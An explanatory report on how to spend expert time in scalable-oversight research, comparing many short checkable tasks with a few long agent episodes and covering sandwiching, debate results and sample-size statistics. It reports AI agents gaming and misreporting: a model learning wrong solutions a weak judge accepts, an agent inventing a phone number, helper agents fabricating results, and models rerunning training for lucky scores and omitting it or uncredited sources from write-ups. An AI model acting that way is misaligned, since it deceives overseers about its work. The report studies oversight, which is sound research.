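# Few long episodes or many short tasks: how to spend expert time in AI oversight research

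## What an oversight experiment measures and what expert time pays for

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot readily check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of using limited human supervision effectively when training AI models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. According to the 2026 paper, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so the evidence about them comes mainly from experiments.

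An oversight protocol is a procedure for judging AI work. A person might review the work unaided, with a second AI that points out faults, or after two AIs have argued opposite sides (debate). Experiments test whether a protocol helps people judge correctly, so somebody has to establish the correct judgement. On difficult work only specialists can do this, and their time is scarce. Researchers can spend it on a few realistic runs of an AI agent, on many small items, or on a mix of the two. An agent is a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. No published experiment appears to have run the same protocols on matched short and long tasks, so much of the evidence on this choice comes instead from tests of AI agents, medical examinations and clinical trials.

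### The three roles

In an oversight experiment, an AI system produces a piece of work, such as an answer, a program or a research report. A judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model, inspects it with whatever help the protocol allows and gives a verdict, such as that the program contains a fault. An expert grader examines the same work separately and decides what the verdict should have been.

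The judge's accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the expert's. The protocol effect is how much a protocol changes that accuracy from a baseline. If reviewers are right 60% of the time unaided and 70% of the time with an AI critic, the critic's protocol effect is 10 percentage points.

Experts spend their time creating the answer key. Once an expert has graded a piece of work, any number of judges can evaluate it under any number of protocols without further work from the expert. The available expert time therefore limits how many different pieces of work the experiment can include.

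### Sandwiching

When a system is better than any expert, nobody can tell researchers whether a protocol has led a judge to the right answer. To get around this, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for methods that let the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

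Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design. The non-experts may use the model in many ways, but they get no help from the experts, not even through existing written material. They continue until they are convinced that the model performs the task well. The experts step in only after that, to assess how far the non-experts succeeded. In an example that goes back to Cotra, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

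To show that suitable tasks exist, Bowman and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU holds exam questions in 57 subjects, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY holds questions about long stories and articles. A careful reader can answer these, so the experimenters limited what participants could learn by giving them five minutes for a text that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Five people worked on each collection. They answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and another 100 on their own.

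| Percentage of questions right | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Plain conversation with the model thus had a protocol effect of about 18 points on MMLU and 28 on timed QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept, and it has several weaknesses. They excluded the best participant in each group, who had beaten the model unaided and so violated the design's central assumption, and the averages are based on four people per task. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not. They also sometimes believed confident falsehoods. On the MMLU questions where their pooled vote showed the greatest confidence, it was right 81% of the time. Later experiments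 have used more elaborate protocols, including debate.

### What it costs to know the right answer

Bowman and colleagues scored the participants in that experiment against existing answers, with no expert grading, and counted this among their departures from the full design. For MMLU, the people who wrote the source material had already done the experts' work. Students had collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources such as practice papers for medical licensing (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*).

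The answer key for *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) cost more, at $9.10 per question, including discarded ones. Three to five people read each text without a time limit and answered its 20 questions in 50 to 60 minutes, and a majority vote determined the correct answers. With five readers, that is about 15 minutes of work per question. But any careful reader could do this work, and other experiments have since reused the key, including the sandwiching test.

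A multiple-choice question has only a few possible responses, so one recorded answer is enough to grade every future attempt. A day of agent work has no such answer key, because two runs on the same task can take different routes to different results, and judging one tells the expert little about the other. The expert also has to work out what the agent did before deciding whether it was right.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days to answer the research questions of unpublished papers, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Grading required specialists in the exact question and took days, so the study covers only two papers. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a run from the same series of tests in which the agent made about 554 tool calls, delegated work to helper agents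 79 times and generated 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch, and found that an expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt. All these runs come from tests of what agents can do, not from experiments on oversight protocols, although Starace and colleagues also scored AI judges against the verdicts of human experts. Expert graders do the same job in both kinds of study, so oversight experiments with similar runs should need roughly as much expert time.

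Expert verdicts are also less certain than an answer key. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished work from their own occupations and agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only about 68% of them.

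Random grading errors make protocols look less effective than they are. If verdicts are yes or no and the grader is wrong on one item in ten, independently of the judge, a protocol that raises the judge's accuracy by 10 percentage points will appear to raise it by only 8.

### What "long" means

The most common measure of a task's length is human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it, however long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. By this measure, a long episode is one complete run of an agent on work that would take a skilled person several hours or more. The human times are often estimates. For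 *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured them on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of stages in a task that someone can check separately from the depth of dependence, which is the longest chain of stages where each builds on the one before. Working time combines the two, so two tasks can take a person equally long and differ widely in depth. A hundred unrelated renamings in a program make many stages and almost no depth. Moving the program to a new database layout may take only four stages, but the storage code has to fit the layout, the interface has to fit the storage code, and the programs that use the interface have to fit the interface.

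The length of the record also matters. The record is everything the agent wrote and did that a grader may have to read. Pilditch and colleagues mention hundreds or thousands of pages. A long record doesn't necessarily mean a long task, because repeatedly retrying a failed step also makes the record long.

These differences matter a good deal when budgeting expert time. Several graders can divide up a hundred renamings or check a sample of them. But someone has to follow a deep chain all the way through, because a late stage can look right by itself and still rest on an early mistake. Grading time also varies as a share of working time. On the public part of GDPval, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one, a little over a quarter as long, according to *Counting the Bandages* (2026).

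### Short tasks that stand alone and short tasks cut from an episode

A short task is one that an expert can grade in minutes. Researchers can write it to stand alone, like an exam question, and include everything the expert needs to grade it. They can also extract it from a long episode, for example by taking one claim from an agent's report or one change to a program.

Starace and colleagues worked with the original authors of 20 papers to break the papers' replication into 8,316 separate requirements, dividing them until they estimated that an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. That estimate assumes the grader already knows the paper, and each paper's list took several weeks to prepare, so grading time alone understates the total expert time needed.

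Arguments for and against short tasks often apply to only one of the two kinds, stand-alone tasks or pieces of a longer episode. A stand-alone task can be perfectly clear but bear little resemblance to what agents do. A piece of an episode comes from real agent work, but judging whether it is correct may require information from elsewhere in the run. Pieces of the same run also tend to be more alike than pieces of different runs.

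Splitting a task into parts can also be an oversight protocol. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes protocols in which people check the easier parts of a hard task and combine those judgements into a verdict on the whole, but says it is unclear whether existing proposals work for open-ended research. In these protocols the judge works on the parts, but the expert grader may still have to assess the entire episode to find out whether the combined verdict was right.

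### Standard error and external validity

The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance between it and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give. External validity is how well a finding holds outside the conditions of the study. More data of the same kind reduces the standard error but does not improve external validity.

METR's study examined software changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with automated tests. Maintainers would have accepted the changes at a rate about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, after an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The standard error was 2.7 points, so a repeat with a very large number of similar changes would probably give a gap within five or six points of 24. Ten thousand more automated test results would have made the pass rate very precise but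 would not have revealed the gap.

That study compared two ways of grading the same work, so it is not evidence about short and long tasks. The corresponding worry in oversight research is a length gap, where a protocol has a different effect on short tasks than on long episodes. An AI critic might raise accuracy by 15 points on single claims and by 3 on whole research projects, or the other way round, and a team that grades only short tasks would not detect the difference.

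### A budget of 200 expert hours

Suppose a research team has 200 hours of expert time, and grading takes 8 hours for a long episode and 20 minutes for a short task. The team can grade 200 ÷ 8 = 25 long episodes or 200 × 3 = 600 short tasks. It can also grade a mix, with each long episode replacing 24 short tasks. For example, grading ten long episodes leaves time for 360 short tasks.

These figures are illustrative, and real ones vary widely. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent 919 hours writing, not applying, 3,108 marking schemes, or 17.7 minutes each. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), expert annotators took 68 minutes per case to compare two sets of plans and code for testing an agent. A review took under two hours in GDPval and tens of hours in PaperBench. The budget would cover a hundred episodes at two hours each,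 but only six at thirty hours each.

The example leaves out the cost of writing tasks, running agents and paying judges. It also assumes one grader per item. Experts often disagree, so a careful team might want two, which would leave 12 long episodes or 300 short tasks.

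## The case for many short tasks

With 200 expert hours, the team in the example can grade 600 short tasks or 25 long episodes. An oversight experiment counts judges' errors by comparing their answers with a set of verdicts, so its results are only as good as those verdicts. Short tasks offer the most reliable verdicts for the least money, and this argument for them holds even if they don't resemble the work people will eventually have to supervise.

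Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal make this argument directly in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). They want to know whether debate can improve reward labels, the verdicts used in training to reward or penalise an AI's answers. They are ultimately interested in research proposals, experimental plans and long agent runs, but "if we start there, we cannot tell whether the reward labels are right". So they began with programming problems and logic puzzles, where a computer can check every answer.

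### What a known answer makes possible

Some errors by judges can't be detected without an answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that decided its rewards. The known answers were kept out of the debate training and used only to monitor it. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without one. Anyone who saw only the rewards would have taken the failing run for a success. Training also generates new solutions at every step, far too many for experts to grade, but they can all be checked against a list of final answers.

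Researchers who know the answer to a question can also instruct an AI to argue for a false one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think this matters because a judge's accuracy can be misleading. If an AI chooses its own answer, a judge who always believes it would score well on easy questions without providing any oversight, because today's models usually get them right. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to a truthful AI's answer and 0.6 to a lying AI's answer, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. They compared ten versions of four protocols this way on 100 school mathematics questions, and debate did best.

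Comparisons like these are cheap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) estimates that running four protocols on nearly a thousand programming problems cost about $130 for one pair of models, not counting the original solutions or any failed runs. Graded long episodes can also be reused, but each judge needs far longer to review one, and a few dozen episodes are too few to distinguish protocols that differ by a few points.

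However, the answer key may be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that 171 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular programming test, had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test counted only nine as correct, so a judge who accepted a correct program was marked wrong. Repairing the tasks raised judges' measured accuracy by 20 to 25 points. A later and broader review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* flagged 57% of the tasks. Such flaws can distort comparisons between protocols as well as the scores, because a critic can truthfully predict that a correct program will fail a bad test. These flaws are easier to find and repair in short tasks, but researchers still have to check for them.

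### Oversight through small checks

Debate is another reason to use short tasks. A judge who can't assess a large piece of work may still be able to assess one objection to it. Elasky and colleagues describe the critic as directing the disagreement at one part of the task, which replaces a large problem with a smaller one. The judge might then do much the same kind of check for ten minutes of work as for ten days of it, such as seeing if an input breaks the program or if a figure matches its source. If so, an experiment on short tasks would test the step on which the whole protocol depends.

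Results from short tasks carry over to long episodes more reliably when judges fail than when they succeed. If judges can't verify a simple objection to a 50-line program, we have little reason to expect them to verify one buried in a long agent run. But judges who succeed on short tasks may still fail on a long run, because someone first has to find the fault in the record, and because the whole can be wrong even when each part looks sound.

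### Debate on programming and logic tasks

Elasky and colleagues tested the idea with pairs of models, a stronger one as debater and a weaker one as judge. The debater, as proposer, wrote a solution, and the judge had to decide whether it was correct. Under consultancy, the baseline, the proposer then defended its solution unopposed. Under debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic. It read the solution, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its view while the proposer replied. Debate in the strict sense puts two AIs on opposite sides, but this critic was free to agree with the proposer. One commenter on the post thought the setup was closer to a grader with extra help.

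The programming problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems with hidden tests. The logic puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

Their main measure is macro-F1, which stops a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. It is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for the class of correct solutions and one for the class of incorrect solutions. For each class, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right, recall is the share of the class that the judge identifies, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If 60.8% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is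 0.756 for the correct solutions but zero for the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

| Debater / judge | Tasks | Debate's gain in macro-F1, points (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 119 logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 120 logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 976 programming | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 7.6 |
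| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 975 programming | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 988 programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.6 |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. The debate protocol raised their plain accuracy by 8 to 11 points, which is less than the headline figures but still substantial. For the other two pairs, the experiment could have missed a macro-F1 gain of up to 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With the Gemini pair, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 18.3% of all tasks to 8.3%. Accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful kind of error in training because it rewards bad work. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

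Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own verification in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. An AI model classified the transcripts for this analysis, and nobody has compared its classifications with a human reader's.

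It is less clear how much checking the successful judges did. In the version of the post rewritten on 7 June 2026, Elasky and colleagues say that judges are probably "rubber stamping" the critic. In the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A judge who simply copied the critic would have scored zero in the second case, but the critic also tends to be wrong on harder problems, so we can't tell from these figures how independent the judge was. This matters for the argument about small checks because, if judges mostly defer, the experiment measures how good critics are at short problems, and we would still need to find out how good they are at long ones.

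Debate's gain over consultancy also depends on how well consultancy does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a test that kept the stronger Qwen pair's solutions and speeches the same and changed only the judging. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. A stronger judge cut it to 3.3, and both changes together cut it to 1.9, too small to distinguish from zero. Debate scored about the same every time, while consultancy improved. By the same logic, a critic could help more on long episodes, where judges working alone are likely to do worse, if the critic can still find the faults.

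### The tree-construction example

One programming problem shows what a small check looks like. Given two numbers, n and s, the program has to build a tree of n points with a single root, in which the subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if that is impossible. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it.

The sum is smallest when every other point is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has n points and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, which gives n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected s as too small only if it was below n. For n = 3 and s = 3, the smallest possible sum is 5, so the program should have printed "No", but it printed "Yes" and a tree with a sum of 5. It passed only 4 of its 10 hidden tests.

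Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the judge rejected it. Elasky and colleagues report that the critic had pointed out the 2n − 1 minimum and supplied a failing case, which the judge confirmed.

The transcript in the appendix to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* doesn't support that account. The critic officially agreed with the proposer and defended the program throughout. The judge picked n = 3 and s = 3 itself, traced the program, and wrote that the critique had missed the bug. The critic had worked out the 2n − 1 minimum while preparing its speech but kept to its original position, and it is unclear whether the judge saw this reasoning. The example shows one small check settling whether a whole program is correct, but it doesn't show a critic providing that check.

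The paper's logic example fits the theory more closely. The critic again agreed with a wrong answer, but it had first raised and then dropped an objection, which the judge used to reject the grid.

A failure with the gpt-oss pair is clearer. The proposer's program printed 4 for n = 0, where the correct answer was 1, and the critic identified that case. The judge responded with a table of checks in which it cited a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain. It then dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

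Outsiders can find a discrepancy like the one in the tree example because the whole exchange is short enough to read in one sitting and the arithmetic takes a minute. Few people would catch a similar mistake in an account of an agent run whose record is a thousand pages long.

### What the results do not establish

Elasky and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general law about critics and judges, and the size of the gain depends on the judge's prompt. Programming and ARC puzzles have checkable answers, unlike the areas the researchers care about most. Better verdicts don't guarantee that an AI trained on them will improve or stay reliable. A correct objection is useless if the judge doesn't check it. They describe the work as a test of one prerequisite for debate, not yet as evidence that debate works for research assistance or long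 agent runs.

### Many actions and too little time

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) considers the more central problem to be that an AI takes many actions, and people could understand any one of them given enough time but don't have that time for all of them. Shlegeris thinks researchers pay too much attention to actions that no human could ever understand. On this view, oversight methods are valuable because they give better verdicts for the same human effort. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes the same problem in software, where AI-written code is growing faster than the human attention available to review it.

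If Shlegeris is right, experts can, with effort, establish the correct verdict on most of the work that matters. That supports using expert graders in experiments, but it doesn't show that the tasks should be short. His post is about "actions", which may be large. One example in the comments is a complete change to a program, for which the reviewer may have to read the agent's whole record. A commenter suggested the term "subproblems" instead, which would fit short tasks better. The reply was that this is probably equivalent but an odd way to describe what an AI does.

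Shlegeris also suggests that training powerful models might work best with far fewer and much more expensive labels than are common today, and recommends that researchers picture cases they can label themselves, but only a few times and with difficulty. Such cases are more like long episodes than exam questions.

Short tasks can still imitate a shortage of time, as Bowman and colleagues did with their five-minute reading limit. An experiment could vary the limit and measure how much accuracy each protocol gains per minute of the judge's time, which is close to the research Shlegeris asks for. Applying the results to long episodes means assuming that five minutes with a text that takes half an hour to read is like an hour with a week's work. That assumption may fail, because a hurried reader can at least skim all of a short text but may not be able to skim a week's work in an hour.

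### Tasks chosen because they can be checked

One objection is that researchers pick these tasks because the answers are easy to check, while people need oversight most where answers are hard to check. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the problem. If correct answers were available, training could use them directly, without an AI judge. They give the records of coding agents and open-ended research as examples of work without such answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that AI research on alignment will involve arguments that humans may be unable to evaluate.

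A good answer to part of the objection is that the judge doesn't know the truth, even though the experimenters do. A judge who can't see the tests is in much the same position as a supervisor who has no tests. Sandwiching relies on the same gap in knowledge.

But when a task has an answer key, a wrong answer also often has a short, decisive refutation. One failing input proves a program wrong, whereas a poor research plan may rest on a doubtful assumption, and how much that matters is a question of judgement. Debate achieved most of its gains by helping judges reject wrong solutions, where decisive refutations are most useful, so these tasks probably make it look more effective than it would be on tasks without an answer key.

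Results vary even among checkable tasks. Critics wrongly objected to a correct solution in at most 1.7% of the ARC debates but in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates, where a false account of what the code does can sound convincing. Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss pair gained about 6 points over consultancy, compared with almost nothing on programming. But the judge did just as well on the mathematics problems when it saw only the proposer's solution. If a protocol's effect can change this much between programming and mathematics, a result from either is weak evidence about its effect on a week of agent work.

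A short task doesn't need an automatic answer key, though. An expert can spend 20 minutes deciding whether one claim in a research report follows from its data, even if no computer can check the answer. Much of the objection is therefore about automatic grading, not length. The debate experiments on programming and logic graded solutions automatically, so they don't take expert time away from long episodes. Among short tasks, the 200 expert hours are worth spending on those a computer can't grade. But the answers to those tasks are no longer certain, and specialists may disagree about them, as they did in GDPval, so short tasks lose some of their main advantage where experts are needed most.

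Elasky and colleagues plan to move away from automatic keys in stages, first to mathematics graded step by step, then to debates about the records of coding agents, and eventually to long, open-ended work. They hope critics will expose undocumented edits in the agent records, attempts to cheat the grading and efforts to cover them up, all of which can look harmless at any single step.

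## The case for a few long episodes

Other researchers study long, open-ended work, even though this limits them to a handful of cases. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an AI agent a long, messy real task and read the record of the run, or log, instead of averaging scores over many tasks. The paper is about measuring what agents can do, not how well people judge agents' work, so applying its argument to oversight takes an extra step.

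### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Open-world evaluation | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live users, services or platforms | A closed test environment |
| Complexity and duration | Days or weeks of human effort, in many interdependent steps | Minutes or hours |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | A large collection |
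| Human intervention | People may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability under test | People only set up the environment |
| Method of evaluation | Close reading of the logs | One average score |

No single dimension decides whether an evaluation is open-world. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions, over two weeks in a closed environment. Kapoor and colleagues still count this as open-world because it was one long task and was assessed qualitatively. Their typical task takes longer than the few hours that make an episode long in this report, so their argument applies best to the longest episodes.

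Supporters of long episodes think benchmark scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so scores can rise without a matching improvement in real work. Agents can also score too low because they get stuck on incidental obstacles such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. Someone can step in when this happens in a single long run, but not every time it happens across hundreds of tasks. The research group Epoch AI took a similar approach when it tested models on its own staff's regular tasks and judged them by the standards it expects of human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this took more work than most benchmarks but better represented the challenges of a real job. The two best models scored 65% on average.

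Kapoor and colleagues say that researchers need large samples only to measure average performance. One well-documented success may be enough to show what an agent can do at its best. They want such successes to serve as early warnings, since something that works today only with a large budget and some human help may soon be common.

### From capability to oversight

A protocol effect is a difference between two averages, so by Kapoor and colleagues' own reasoning, measuring it takes a large sample. A few long episodes are better suited to showing what can happen. For example, one clear case would show that a judge with an AI critic can accept a research report whose main conclusion is false.

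Best-case results are also less useful in oversight. An agent that publishes an app once, with some help, shows that agents can do it, but a judge that catches a fault once, under favourable conditions, shows little because supervision has to work routinely. The argument for long episodes therefore applies to oversight mainly when they reveal failures, where a protocol lets bad work through.

Such a failure also takes more work to establish than a capability. Anyone can check whether an app is in the store, but to show that a protocol failed, researchers need the agent's work, a judge's verdict and an expert's verdict on the same episode. Although the studies below were not designed as oversight experiments, the app study and one of the two studies of AI research include something close to a judge.

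### The iOS app

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used the model Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. The researchers cared less about its programming than about the paperwork, which included certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, of which the agent spent $25 on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had decided.

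People intervened five times. Four interventions were unavoidable and dealt with a crash in OpenClaw, Apple's block on software operating security dialogs, and the human approval required before release. The fifth was avoidable because the agent already had the login details it needed but had lost track of them. After a prompt from the team, it found a stored key and carried on.

The run had a successful outcome, but the log showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction. The researchers monitored the run daily but found the number only in a later review. The agent didn't always hide its difficulties, since it had asked for help with the login details. The researchers had told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. The log also showed that during the wait,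 without being told to save money, the agent cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3 by handing the status checks to helper agents and shortening its memory files.

Apple's review is the closest thing to a judge in this case. The reviewers approved an app with an invented contact number, a sound switch that did nothing and store screenshots with visible formatting errors. A real review process can therefore pass work with such faults, though one app doesn't show how often that happens. Apple also may not consider these faults a reason to reject an app.

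### Two studies of AI research

Kirgis and colleagues had agents spend six days on the questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors gave clear verdicts on the results. On a conference scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave a 2 to one agent's paper, about the personas that language models adopt. They gave a 1 to the other agent's paper, about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables is built to handle.

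The logs reveal much more about what went wrong than the two rejections do. The agents handled the engineering well, repairing rented servers and running hundreds of experiments, but they gave up on promising ideas too early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 model budget unspent.

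The team also found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before they reached the final papers, so an expert who read only the papers could not have known about them.

Even two long runs can correct researchers' expectations. Before the two runs in this study, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which did not happen. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the team found no sign that they hid or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. If anything, the agents withdrew their more marketable claims.

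The study also comes close to a test of oversight, because AI reviewers assessed the drafts. One helper agent saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, although it mixed the most serious ones in with minor complaints. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. But both final papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both, and Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot establish how accurate the AI reviews were. An oversight experiment needs both good and bad work, and a very small sample may contain only one kind.

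*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI study with a narrower goal. Agents had to invent a training method that would improve a language model as much as a recent human invention they had never seen. That invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after the researchers corrected for the method's slower training and excluded gains that didn't come from the method itself. Fable's method brought no improvement.

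Both models had repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. The transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method and did not mention the source. The researchers noticed partly because Astra had searched the starting code for the method's initials.

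This bears on the case for short tasks with automatic answer keys. Epoch's task had a numerical score, but the score was misleading because of how the agent had obtained it, and someone had to read the record to find that out. METR (2026) had a similar difficulty when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The result depended heavily on what the evaluators detected in the runs and how they treated it. According to the trade publication R&D World, discarding the affected runs removed the data for several long tasks. The remaining runs gave an estimate of 71 hours for the length of task the model could manage, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

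The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also show how risky it is to generalise from one episode. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with this model, and it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. In Epoch's study, the same model left its reruns out of the write-up. The tasks differed, and an agent may report its work less honestly when it has a score to beat than when it has a paper to write. A team that had run only one of these studies could easily have misjudged the model's honesty.

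### What 25 episodes can show

If the team with 200 expert hours spends them all on 25 long episodes, a single failure would refute a claim that a protocol never fails in that way. This holds however the team chose the episodes, as long as the expert's verdict is right.

If the team sees no failures, it can only put an upper limit on how common they are. If each episode independently has a chance p of a failure, the chance of 25 episodes without a failure is (1 − p)²⁵. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. So 25 episodes without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of about one in nine.

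Rare failures may not appear at all. A failure that occurs in 5% of episodes has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of appearing at least once in 25 episodes. The table gives the chances for other rates and smaller samples.

| | 4 episodes | 12 episodes | 25 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a failure with a 1% rate | 4% | 11% | 22% |
| Chance of seeing a failure with a 5% rate | 19% | 46% | 72% |
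| Chance of seeing a failure with a 10% rate | 34% | 72% | 93% |
| 95% upper bound after no failures | 53% | 22% | 11% |

The smaller samples are realistic. With two graders per episode, the budget covers only 12. Judges can wrongly accept only faulty episodes, so if half of the 25 contain a serious fault, the team has about 12 chances to see that error. Reading logs closely takes even longer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports over a hundred hours spent on the agents' logs for the two rejected papers, on top of the days the original authors spent grading. At 50 hours per paper, 200 hours would cover four. The team would understand those four very well, but would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of episodes.

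The upper bounds also assume that the episodes are a random sample of the work people will have to supervise. In practice, researchers pick tasks by hand and runs of the same model may share weaknesses, so a clean record is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Similarly, one success in one attempt, like the iOS app, rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off success is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go, and recommend reporting success rates at a given budget where researchers can afford it.

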